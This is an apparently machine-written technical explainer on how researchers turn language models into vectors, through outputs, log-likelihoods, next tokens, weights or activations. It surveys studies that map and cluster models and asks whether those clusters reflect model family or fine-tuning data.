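# Clustering language-model embeddings to compare the effects of model family and training data

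## Background: language models as points on a map

Clustering language-model embeddings is a way to compare whole language models. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and thousands are free to download. Researchers give every model the same inputs, turn each model's output into a list of numbers, and plot each list as a point. Models that behave alike should lie close together. Researchers then usually look for what neighbouring models have in common, such as their developer or training data.

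Suppose a researcher trains two released models on each of two sets of examples, three times per pairing with different random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training). This gives twelve models. All twelve answer the same hundred questions, and each is plotted as one point based on its answers. The researcher colours the points by starting model, then by training set, and checks which colouring gives the cleaner groups. Cleaner groups by starting model would suggest, but not prove, that the starting model shapes the answers more than the training examples do. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports a similar experiment on cognitive biases.

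### The models and their vectors

A language model consists mainly of a tokenizer, which cuts text into words or parts of words called tokens, and a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large, generic body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, so that the model learns to do what a user asks.

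A base model is the model that fine-tuning starts from. Often it has only been pretrained, but it can also be a released model that has already been instruction-tuned.

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many experiments use LoRA adapters. The experimenter keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it, (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, the experimenter can merge the addition permanently into W. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) did this with 2,000 small models, and the merged models had exactly the same architecture as models without fine-tuning.

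An experimenter can make a prompted model without further training by putting a fixed text before every question and treating the model and text together as a separate model. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) made 550 such models from a single Llama 2 chat model. Half of the added texts were about Ronald Fisher's statistical achievements, and half were about his part in the eugenics movement.

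To represent a model as numbers, researchers mostly use its outputs or its activations. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. Written outputs must first be converted into vectors, often by a separate model called a text encoder.

The word "embedding" can be confusing here because language models also produce embeddings. A token embedding is a vector for one token, and a sentence embedding is a vector for one passage. A model vector, which papers also call a model embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a whole model. Probe prompts are the fixed inputs given to every model to obtain its vector. In the Fisher experiment, each of the 550 prompted models answered 100 questions, so each had 100 response vectors but only one point on the plot.

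Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) mapped 552 language models in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. Qwen, Mistral and Llama models form coherent regions on the map, and neighbouring models have similar average benchmark scores. A clear pattern by model type therefore does not rule out a pattern by another label, such as benchmark score. Changing the prompts, by repeating them or adding a request to think step by step, also moved the models in systematic directions.

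### What "family" and "training dataset" mean

A family is a set of models that share a name and a developer, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or the Pythia models of the research group EleutherAI. Members also tend to share an architecture (the arrangement of the layers), a tokenizer and a pretraining corpus. Some start from the same initial weights, and the developer probably gives them similar later training. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) uses similarity within a family as its baseline because models from one provider share training pipelines. "Family" therefore combines several factors, any of which could explain a cluster of Llama models.

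Papers use "family" and "lineage" differently, which makes their results harder to compare. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) applies the term "Qwen 2.5-7B family" to 143 models descended from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Lineage, meaning descent by weights, is the better word for that relation. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) counts Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as two separate lineages because neither was made by further training the other. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines a lineage as a tree with a pretrained model at the root, in which every other model has exactly one parent. Some of the 143 Qwen descendants don't fit this definition because they are merged models, whose makers averaged the weights of several parents.

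"Training dataset" is also ambiguous. It can mean the pretraining corpus, which for a modern model runs to trillions of tokens, or the fine-tuning data, which may be a few hundred examples. "Family" already includes the pretraining corpus, so family and training data are separate factors only if "training data" means the fine-tuning data.

### Two hard cases

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1, along with six smaller models trained on its outputs, a process known as distillation. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models on the same 800,000 samples. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has the architecture, tokenizer and starting weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but DeepSeek did its last round of training. It could therefore be grouped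 with either the Qwen models or DeepSeek's.

Whether a distilled model is matched to its base model or its teacher depends on the measurement. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave each model 250 short prompts, recorded the 20 tokens it ranked most likely to come next, and scored each pair of models by the overlap between these sets. For all five distilled models tested, the true base model was among the two nearest of 33 candidates. For the 7B model it came first, with an overlap of 0.31 against 0.24 for the runner-up. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted patterns of parts of speech in full responses, rather than words, to identify which of several possible teachers a model had learned from. On all four of their prompt sets, the method picked DeepSeek-R1 for the 1.5B and 7B distilled models and for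 twelve further models descended from them, but not for the two Qwen base models.

These findings are compatible. Wu and colleagues used likely next tokens to look for the nearest relative in a pool that did not contain DeepSeek-R1 itself, while Jang and colleagues used sentence structure to look for a teacher. A distilled model can resemble its base in its likely next tokens and its teacher in its sentence structure.

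Whoever assigns the labels still has to put the model in a group. Wu and colleagues sorted their 32 models from nine developer families into eleven lineage groups, with separate groups for the distilled Qwen models, the distilled Llama model and the mathematics-specialised Qwen model. That choice seems sensible, but a different one would have changed how closely the models in each group clustered.

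The second hard case is two models from the same developer that share no weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained from separate random initialisations. The order of the hidden units in a network is arbitrary, so the units of two models that started separately match position by position only by chance. If one model descends from the other, the units still match. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B gave a p-value of 0.571, so there was no sign of shared weights. The 7B models of the first and second Llama generations, which are documented as having separate origins, also tested as independent. But Llama 2 70B and Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent, because Mistral's model is derived from Meta's weights.

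Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs. By that standard, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is related to its Qwen base but not to DeepSeek-R1, even if its text resembles DeepSeek-R1's.

However, models can behave alike without sharing weights. In the token-overlap scores of Wu and colleagues, successive generations from one developer average 0.37, close to the 0.39 for distilled models and their bases and well above the 0.22 for pairs with no documented relationship. The highest average, 0.48, belongs to Pythia models of different sizes, which share their pretraining data and recipe but no weights. The 0.48 and 0.39 averages rest on three pairs each, so their exact order is uncertain, but they are enough to show that a tight cluster does not prove common descent.

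### Measuring how well a label groups the models

Judging by eye which colouring is cleaner is unreliable, so researchers usually compute a silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models with the same label. Let b be its average distance to the models of the nearest group with a different label. The score is

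s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the model lies much closer to its own group than to any other, a value near 0 means it lies between groups, and a negative value means another group is closer than its own. The score for a whole labelling is the average over all models. *Delta Activations* (Xu, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) uses this average. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.5 is reasonable and one above 0.7 is strong, although vectors with many dimensions seldom reach such values.

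Suppose the twelve models from the opening case sit at the corners of a rectangle, with three seeds at each corner. Changing the base model moves a point 4 units sideways, and changing the fine-tuning data moves it 1 unit up. With the base model as the label, a is 0.6, b is about 4.06, and the score is 0.85. With the fine-tuning data as the label, a is 2.4, b is about 2.56, and the score is 0.06.

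Grouping the models by base model gives a much higher silhouette score than grouping them by fine-tuning data. Yet in this example the fine-tuning data move every model by the same amount in the same direction. A silhouette score near zero can mean either that a factor has no effect or that a larger factor masks its effect.

### From a cluster to a cause

The step from "these models cluster by family" to "family drives this behaviour" needs five premises.

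1. **The vector records the behaviour in question.** The distilled Qwen models show how much hangs on this. A vector of likely next tokens and a vector of sentence patterns bring out different relatives, and neither need contain much information about, say, how often a model refuses a harmful request.

2. **Distances between vectors reflect differences in behaviour.** Part of a distance can come from something else. Wu and colleagues compared the tokens that one model gave for one prompt with the tokens that another model gave for an unrelated prompt. The average overlap was 0.089 for pairs with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for pairs with different ones. Some of the apparent likeness within a family is therefore likeness of vocabulary, and it is there whatever the question.

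3. **The picture keeps the distances.** The vectors behind the map of 552 models have one number for every prompt and response in the text set, and the page has two dimensions. Some distances have to change on the way, and a gap on the page may be much smaller, or absent, in the full vectors. A silhouette score computed on the full vectors does not need this premise, but a reader's impression of the plot does.

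4. **The grouping beats chance and rival labels.** It matters what "grouping" means here. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) looked up the nearest neighbour of each of 163 models and found the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. When the same study cut its models into 19 clusters, the clusters hardly matched the families at all: the agreement was 0.023 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The paper puts this down partly to a catch-all "other" label and to families with a single member. Even a grouping that clearly beats chance may be worse than the one that another label gives.

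5. **The label does not stand in for another factor.** When two factors vary together, nobody can tell the effect of one from that of the other, a problem known as confounding. Wu and colleagues ran into it with tokenizers. Their pool had no two models of the same lineage group with different tokenizers, so they could not directly measure how well the groups hold up once the tokenizer changes. The twelve-model case avoids one such tangle, because every base model meets every fine-tuning dataset. It leaves the other in place, since models A and B may still differ in architecture, tokenizer, pretraining corpus and initial weights all at once.

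## Vectors built from what a model outputs

Five methods build model vectors from outputs alone, and the choice of method determines what the vector records. Two methods turn the model's written answers into vectors. The other three use the probability the model gives to fixed texts, the next token it picks, or whether it answers test questions correctly.

### Averaged answers

Helm and colleagues placed their 550 Fisher models on a plane with a method called the data kernel perspective space. It needs nothing but written answers, so it also works on models that a company offers only through an online interface. It has four steps:

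1. Ask each of n models the same m questions, r times each.
2. Turn every answer into a vector of p numbers with a text encoder.
3. Average the r vectors for each question. This gives model i a table X̄ᵢ with m rows and p columns.
4. Compute the distance between every two tables, and look for points in a few dimensions that reproduce those distances.

The distance is

Dᵢⱼ = (1/m) ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ‖_F

The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, of the difference between the tables is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multidimensional scaling looks for points zᵢ whose pairwise distances match the distances Dᵢⱼ. One version minimizes the sum of (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − Dᵢⱼ)² over all pairs. Rotating, mirroring or shifting all the points together leaves every distance the same, so the axes have no fixed meaning.

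In the Fisher experiment, the first axis separated the models with statistics texts from those with eugenics texts. Helm and colleagues also repeatedly asked each model whether Fisher was great, which was not one of the 100 questions used to make the map. They could still predict how often a model would answer yes from its nearest neighbour, and the error shrank as they added models and questions.

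The points are estimates, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proved that as the number of repeated answers grows, the distances between estimated points approach those that unlimited sampling would give (strictly, along a subsequence of sample sizes). If the number of questions grows too, the average variance of the answers, divided by the number of repeats r, must go to zero. Real models write answers of limited length, which keeps the variance bounded, so adding repeats is enough to meet this condition.

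For a fixed set of questions, dividing by m only changes the scale of the map. But if the encoder's vectors have bounded length, the Frobenius norm grows no faster than √m, so dividing by m shrinks every distance between models towards zero as questions are added. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, divide by √m instead, which avoids this shrinkage, and the same variance condition still suffices.

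Their paper also covers finite samples. With high probability, the error in the points is at most a factor times

n/√(mr) + a term that shrinks like 1/r

The factor depends on how widely the true points spread. If the number of questions is fixed, r must grow faster than n². The proof assumes that the averaged answers have light tails and that the true points fit in a fixed number of dimensions. A collection with a few base models and many fine-tuned versions of each is a favourable case.

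Meeting these requirements takes many answers in practice. In a test with Google's Gemma 2 2B and two questions, the researchers drew about 3,800 answers per question for a collection of 20 models. The error was 0.0077, below the bound of 0.0184. The bound also held in all their simulations, but they had set its unknown constant by hand, which weakens that evidence. Helm and colleagues used only one answer per question. For their 550 models and 100 questions, n/√(mr) is 55, far above the small values that the theorem requires. Their map still separated the two groups, probably because the added texts changed the answers so much.

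Both sets of theorems concern the noise from sampling answers. The true positions still depend on the questions and the text encoder, and another experiment by Helm and colleagues shows how much the questions matter. They trained 50 LoRA adapters on one Llama 2 chat model, each with 500 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo Answers. Pairs about politics and government stood in for sensitive data. Half of the adapters' training sets contained no such pairs, and the rest contained varying amounts.

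The two halves separated on the map with ten questions about politics, but not easily with ten questions on topics no adapter had trained on. The researchers then fitted the line that best divides the groups and compared each adapter's position along it with its share of political data. The rank correlation was 0.42 with political questions and 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, with off-topic ones. A classifier needed about 50 off-topic questions to do as well as it did with ten political ones.

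All 50 adapters share a base model, so model family cannot explain the separation. Their fine-tuning data can explain it, though a researcher who had asked only the ten off-topic questions might have concluded that the data made little difference.

Helm and colleagues also compared this kind of vector with lineage as a way to predict a model's behaviour. They took 58 models linked by fine-tuning or merging and predicted how toxic each one's text was, using either the average score of its direct relatives or the score of its nearest neighbour on the map. Given enough prompts, the neighbour's score was the better predictor, and the same held for a measure of social bias. The comparison somewhat favours the map, because its prompts came from the same collections that the researchers used to score toxicity and bias. Still, it suggests that examining a model's behaviour is useful even when its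 ancestry is known.

### Probabilities of fixed texts

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes a map for which no model has to write anything. The researchers cut 10,000 short passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and computed how probable each of 1,018 models finds each passage. The model vector is the list of the logarithms of these probabilities:

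ℓᵢ = (log pᵢ(x₁), …, log pᵢ(x_N))

This takes about ten minutes per 7B model on one graphics processor. It requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which most commercial chat services do not offer.

Next comes double centring. The researchers subtract each model's own average from its vector, and then subtract each passage's average over all models. Suppose models A, B and C give three passages these log-probabilities:

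| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| B | −110 | −210 | −310 |
| C | −100 | −220 | −280 |

After the first subtraction, A and B have identical vectors, even though B assigns every passage a lower probability. A and C still differ by 0, 20 and −20. The second subtraction shifts all models by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same.

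The reason for choosing this distance is its link to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) is the average of δ = log pᵢ(x) − log pⱼ(x) over texts x drawn from model i. If qᵢ is the double-centred vector, then

2 KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N

The paper proves this with the theory of exponential families, but a short expansion shows roughly why it holds. Model j's probabilities add up to 1, so the average of e^(−δ) over texts from model i is exactly 1. For small δ, e^(−δ) is roughly 1 − δ + δ²/2, so the average of δ must be about half the average of δ². Since the average of δ is then very small, the average of δ² is nearly the variance of δ, which the squared distance divided by N estimates. In the example, the squared distance between A and C is 800. Dividing by the number of passages, three, and then by two gives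 a KL divergence of about 133.

The passages come from the Pile, not from model i, so the distance is a less accurate estimate of the KL divergence when either model's probabilities are far from the Pile's distribution. The distance can still serve as a feature for such pairs of models.

In a test of the formula on 287 models that share Llama 2's tokenizer, squared distances correlated at 0.904 with an estimate of the KL divergence built from single tokens. The exact divergence can't be computed because that would require summing over all possible texts.

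On the resulting map, each model type, such as Llama 2, Mistral or Gemma, tends to form its own region. A second colouring of the same points shows the category of the Pile on which each model did best relative to the other models, and neighbours again share a colour. Programming models from several developers gather in one compact area, which coincides with the area of models that do best on text from GitHub and Stack Exchange.

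The lists of nearest neighbours show both patterns. Of the ten models closest to Meta's Llama 3 8B, nine have Llama 3 in their names. The ten closest to CodeGemma 2B, a Gemma model that Google trained further on code, are all programming models, and none is Google's. Further training seems to have outweighed family in this case, but it was on a far larger scale than ordinary fine-tuning. CodeGemma's neighbours are also much farther away. The estimated KL divergence from Llama 3 8B to its tenth neighbour is 222, while CodeGemma's nearest neighbour is at 1,655, or about 2.5 extra bits for every byte of text. The closeness assumption is questionable at a divergence that large.

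The double-centred vectors have 10,000 entries, but 42 dimensions hold 90% of their variation and 82 hold 95%. The printed map has only two dimensions. The researchers produced it with t-SNE, which introduces its own distortions of distance.

They also drew their main maps from the raw vectors, without centring. The squared distance between two raw vectors is the squared distance between the centred vectors plus N times the squared difference between the two models' average log-probabilities. Two models can therefore lie apart on the published map simply because one assigns the passages higher probability overall.

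Some of the models had trained on the Pile, so the test texts were already in their training data, a problem known as data leakage. These models assigned the passages higher probabilities than their benchmark scores would predict, and on the map they occupy the same places as the models that exceed the prediction most. Centring removes a boost that is equal for all passages, but not one that varies between passages. The leakage is also a finding, because it is an effect of pretraining data that a family label would hide.

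The vectors predict benchmark scores well, with a correlation of 0.976 for the average over six benchmarks. But the paper splits its models at random and acknowledges that closely related models could therefore appear in both the training set and the test set. The accuracy of a prediction may depend mainly on having a model's relatives in the training set.

### Next tokens as genes

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) avoided that problem by leaving out a whole model family at a time. Its vectors predicted the missing family's benchmark scores with an average correlation of 0.68. The method and the models also differ, so the drop from 0.976 does not measure how much relatives help, but it is a reason to be cautious about high scores on random splits.

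PhyloLM borrows its distance from population genetics. A short piece of text plays the part of a gene, and the tokens that may follow it are the variants of that gene. A model corresponds to a population, in which each variant has a certain frequency. For models A and B, the similarity is

S(A, B) = Σ P_A(t|c) P_B(t|c) / √( Σ P_A(t|c)² · Σ P_B(t|c)² )

where the sums run over all contexts c and all tokens t. The distance is −log S. If A continues a single context with "the" half of the time and "a" the other half, while B always picks "the", then S is 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71, and the distance is about 0.35.

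Yax and colleagues estimated token frequencies from 32 samples for each of 128 contexts, taken from mathematical web pages or from solutions to programming problems. With too few samples, two models rarely produce the same token, so all models look unrelated. When models use different tokenizers, the method compares the first four characters of the continuation instead of the first token, so "Biden" counts as the same answer whether a model writes it as one token or two.

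They applied this to 111 open and 45 closed models and drew family trees from the distances. For five fine-tuned descendants of Mistral 7B, the tree built from the mathematical contexts matched the documented lineage exactly. The tree built from the programming contexts also had the right branching, but the algorithm put the root in the wrong place.

Among all models that complete raw text, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom formed clear groups, and Llama split further by version and size. Pythia, Meta's OPT and one of the Falcon models were mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that all three trained on some version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Three of OpenAI's early GPT-3 models were close by, and the researchers suggest that these models may have trained on it too.

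If that explanation is right, shared pretraining data can make model families harder to tell apart. But the explanation was proposed only after the tree had been examined, and the trees cannot distinguish the effect of shared data from the effects of other similarities, such as age or ability. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models on different corpora.

Chat services make models harder to compare because they wrap a prompt in hidden markers and sometimes in instructions, so the model does not continue the same text as the others. Only 14 of the 45 closed models received prompts without this wrapping, and Yax and colleagues drew a separate tree for the rest. In that tree, Google's PaLM and Gemini models share a branch and Anthropic's Claude models have their own. The wrapping could explain some of this grouping, because models from the same provider probably receive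 the same markers and instructions.

### Whole answers, end to end

In *LLM DNA* (a separate paper from *TokenPrint*), Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to PhyloLM partly because a next token or four characters may reveal little about what a whole answer means. Their own vector uses complete answers. They had each of 305 models respond to the same 600 prompts, 100 from each of six benchmarks, and embedded every response with a text encoder.

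Up to this point the method resembles the data kernel perspective space with one answer per question. But instead of computing all the distances and then looking for points, Wu and colleagues join a model's 600 response vectors into one long list E and multiply it by a fixed matrix of random numbers:

τ = A E

The result τ has 128 entries, whereas E has almost 2.5 million with an encoder that outputs 4,096 numbers per response. The reduction uses a random matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection of any finite set of K points to a number of dimensions proportional to log(K)/ε² preserves all distances between them to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability. In the experiments, quality levelled off at around 128 dimensions, and four were too few.

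The biological name comes from two properties that Wu and colleagues prove. "Inheritance" means that a model derived from another has a similar vector, and "genetic determinism" means that models with similar vectors behave similarly. The inheritance proof is weaker than its name suggests, because it defines a derived model as one whose behaviour has changed by less than some threshold and then shows that the vector also changes little. Whether real fine-tuning stays below such a threshold has to be tested experimentally.

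Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mathematical examples and measured how far the model's vector moved. Ten examples moved it by 0.69 and 10,000 moved it by 0.80, so ten examples produced about 86% of the shift that 10,000 did.

This result is hard to interpret without a baseline. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so two runs of the unchanged Llama would also lie some distance apart, and part of the 0.69 may be that noise. Even a very short round of fine-tuning may also change the style of the answers, whatever the examples teach. A test with one base model and one kind of data cannot show whether the base model or the fine-tuning data matters more.

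In their main test, Wu and colleagues checked whether the vectors can be used to tell which models are related. They collected 83 pairs that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists as parent and child, added 83 random pairs as unrelated, and trained a classifier on 80% of them. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect classifier.

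| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same organisation means related | 0.606 |
| PhyloLM | 0.788 |
| LLM DNA, largest of three text encoders | 0.979 |
| LLM DNA, two smaller text encoders | 0.990 and 0.992 |

The advantage over PhyloLM is large and does not depend on the encoder. However, the task was fairly easy, because two random models out of 305, from 153 organisations, usually differ in developer, size, age and training data. A harder test would be to have the classifier distinguish parent-child pairs from pairs of models that belong to the same family but share no weights.

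The classifier's mistakes suggest that it would struggle with that. Several of the pairs it wrongly called related match a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model. Wu and colleagues take many such errors as a sign that Hugging Face's records are incomplete, since models of one family are likely to be related. But belonging to the same family does not imply shared lineage. Other mistakes have no obvious explanation. For example, the classifier paired a small Qwen3 model for programming with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

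On a t-SNE plot of all 305 vectors, models from the same organisation and family lie close together. The Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled appear near the Qwen3 cluster, so on this measure they resemble their base more than their teacher. Distances between vectors computed from two separate sets of prompts correlated at 0.78, which suggests that the broad arrangement does not depend on one set.

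### Right and wrong answers

Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmbedLLM*, discarded the wording of answers altogether. They recorded which of 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks each of 112 models got right, and trained a small network to predict this record. The network learns a vector v for each model. It also learns to convert each question, by way of a text encoder, into a vector u of the same length. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

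s = σ( w · (v ⊙ u) + b )

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts all the numbers together until the predictions fit the record as well as possible. In effect, it splits one big table of right and wrong answers into a small table for models and a small table for questions, which is known as matrix factorisation.

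The network was right 74.1% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly. A simpler method, which looked up how the same model had done on similar questions, reached 71.5%. Zhuang and colleagues also report that models with similar characteristics, such as a specialisation in programming, end up close together.

The vectors are learned jointly, which is a drawback for clustering because adding a model requires retraining and can move the existing vectors. *LLM DNA*, by Wu and colleagues, makes this criticism. In the other four methods, adding a model may change the coordinates on a map, but it doesn't change the underlying distance between two existing models.

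A second problem is that the record of right and wrong answers does not determine the distances between models. Under the formula, doubling the first entry of every model vector and halving the first entry of every question vector changes those distances but leaves all predictions the same. Two equally good training runs could therefore give different silhouette scores for the same label.

None of this matters much for routing, the task Zhuang and colleagues had in mind, which means sending each question to a model that will probably answer it correctly. When Wu and colleagues put their vectors into the same routing system, the chosen model was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the learned vectors. Written answers thus seem to contain about as much information about a model's strengths as vectors trained for that purpose.

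### What each vector can miss

Each of these methods represents a model only by a sample of its outputs, so each fails to distinguish some pairs of different models.

| Vector | What the researcher needs | Two models it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data kernel perspective space | Written answers | Same average answer, but one varies much more |
| Log-likelihood vector | Probabilities of given texts | Same probabilities for web text, different conduct in a chat |
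| PhyloLM | Next tokens after a raw text | Same opening words, different continuation |
| LLM DNA | Written answers | Same answers to benchmark questions, different answers elsewhere |
| EmbedLLM | Marked test answers | Same questions right, different tone or opinions |

Averaging a model's answers can hide how much they vary. If one model always gives a lukewarm opinion and another is enthusiastic half of the time and hostile the other half, their averaged vectors could be the same. Helm and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest distances that compare whole distributions of answers.

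A more general problem is that the probe prompts may never bring out a behaviour. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, worked out how quickly adding prompts reduces this risk. If two groups of models differ in one respect, and a randomly chosen prompt has probability ρ of not revealing the difference, then the probability that all m prompts miss it is ρᵐ. With ρ at 0.7, this is 2.8% for 10 prompts and below 0.1% for 20. If a classifier has to detect several separate differences, the probabilities of missing each one add up. Having too few labelled models adds a further term, which extra prompts cannot reduce.

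One experiment used 100 versions of a Mistral model that differed in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In half of them, one sentence told the model to favour natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. Questions that asked for a recommendation revealed the difference better than factual questions did, but a classifier still beat chance with the factual questions. The same was true in two other tasks, one with fine-tuned adapters and one with models that could look up restricted documents. Prompts that reveal nothing about differences of this kind seem to be rare.

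This is less reassuring for someone reading a map, because the classifier had labelled examples and could use them to find a faint signal, whereas an unlabelled plot mostly shows the largest differences. Some behaviours are also much rarer than a preference for natural remedies. If only one prompt in a million triggers a behaviour, 600 random prompts will miss it more than 99.9% of the time, and a model that has it will appear right beside an otherwise identical model that does not.

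## Vectors built from weights and activations

A researcher who can download a model has its weights, which are already a list of numbers, and can record its activations while it processes a prompt. Both kinds of vectors have clustered cleanly by fine-tuning data. But most of these experiments either used a single base model or subtracted the base model's vector, so they provide little evidence about whether model family or training data matters more.

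### Clusters in weight space

*Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* (Gueta, Venezian and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of clustering models by their weights. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with about 120 million weights, on text-classification datasets, using 20 random seeds per dataset. Each model's vector was the difference between its weights and those of the original RoBERTa. An algorithm then sorted the models into twelve clusters, one for each dataset, using the cosine similarity between their vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths.

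The clusters matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. Another test used several training datasets for each of three tasks: classifying topics, classifying sentiment, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three clusters of models matched the tasks with 90% accuracy.

Straight-line distance gave no clear clusters. Gueta and colleagues think this is because weights tend to grow during training, whatever the data. When they varied the number of training examples from 200 to 3,000, the models still grouped by dataset rather than by amount of data.

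Adding a fourth group, models trained on tweets, made the clusters less clean. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 30 out of 100 for this group. A likely reason is that the labels overlap, since a model trained to classify the sentiment of tweets belongs in both the Twitter and sentiment groups.

All of these models had the same base. In an appendix, Gueta and colleagues fine-tuned two separately pretrained versions of RoBERTa-base on the same datasets. This time the models grouped by base, regardless of their fine-tuning data. The researchers say this is because pretraining changes the weights far more than fine-tuning does.

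That result is weak evidence about how the models behave. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the weight vectors of two separately pretrained networks could be far apart even if the networks responded identically to every prompt.

### Different weights for the same model

Raw weight vectors from different architectures usually can't be compared, because they have different lengths and their entries have different roles. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* points out that even within one architecture, different sets of weights can define the same function, so a comparison should treat them as the same point.

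LoRA adapters add a further ambiguity, because the model uses only the product of an adapter's two matrices, B and A. For any invertible matrix G of the right size,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes both matrices but leaves the model unchanged. So if a researcher flattens B and A into one long list, two identical models can end up far apart.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the product as

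BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here each u is an output direction, each v is an input direction, and σ is the strength of the connection between them. This form depends only on the product, apart from the choice of signs and some ties. It also takes little computation, because it can be calculated from the thin matrices without building the full product.

Han and colleagues trained a neural network on this form to predict properties of an adapter's training data. For image-generator adapters trained on photographs of celebrities, the network predicted facial attributes with an AUC of 0.90, while other networks that read the raw matrices reached 0.49 to 0.61. For Llama 3.2 3B adapters trained on text expressing different emotions, its AUC was 0.61, while the networks that read the raw matrices reached 0.49 to 0.52. When Han and colleagues gave their own network the raw matrices of the celebrity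 adapters, its performance dropped almost to the level of the other networks.

The full product can also reveal the training data without a trained network. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) multiplied out adapters that shared a base model and training recipe. The direction of greatest variation among them perfectly separated the adapters by which of two kinds of preference data they were trained on.

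### Delta Activations

Activations avoid the factorisation problem because they depend on the product BA, not on how the adapter stores it. They are also easy to compare between models fine-tuned from the same base, since each entry starts with the same role. Xu and colleagues use this comparability in their Delta Activations method.

A fine-tuned model's speciality sometimes shows in its response to a prompt that specifies no task. Given a template with "Please provide a response" as the instruction and the word "Input" as the input, a model fine-tuned on programming sometimes answered with code to test for prime numbers, and one fine-tuned on medicine sometimes wrote about patients and medications.

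Such answers were only occasional, so the researchers looked at activations instead. Let h_f(x) be the activation vector of model f at the last layer and the last token of prompt x. The model's vector is the average difference from the base model over N prompts:

v_f = (1/N) Σ [h_f(xᵢ) − h_base(xᵢ)]

They used five prompts, the empty template and four paraphrases of it. These five separated the models better than prompts about the domains did. The resulting vector for the 8B Llama model has 4,096 entries. Adding a model to the collection doesn't change the other models' vectors.

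To test the method, Xu and colleagues made three pools of 15 models, one pool each from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Every pool covered five domains: law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and programming. For each domain, they drew three separate sets of 3,000 examples from one dataset and trained a LoRA adapter on each set. They then computed silhouette scores with the domain as the label.

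| Vector | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Activations | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Map of the 1% of weights that changed most | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Text-encoder vectors of the outputs | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Flattened LoRA adapters | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The weights may still contain information about the data, even though the flattened adapters scored poorly. The factorisation problem that Han and colleagues describe probably explains part of the poor score, since the flattened vectors contain the stored matrices and not their product.

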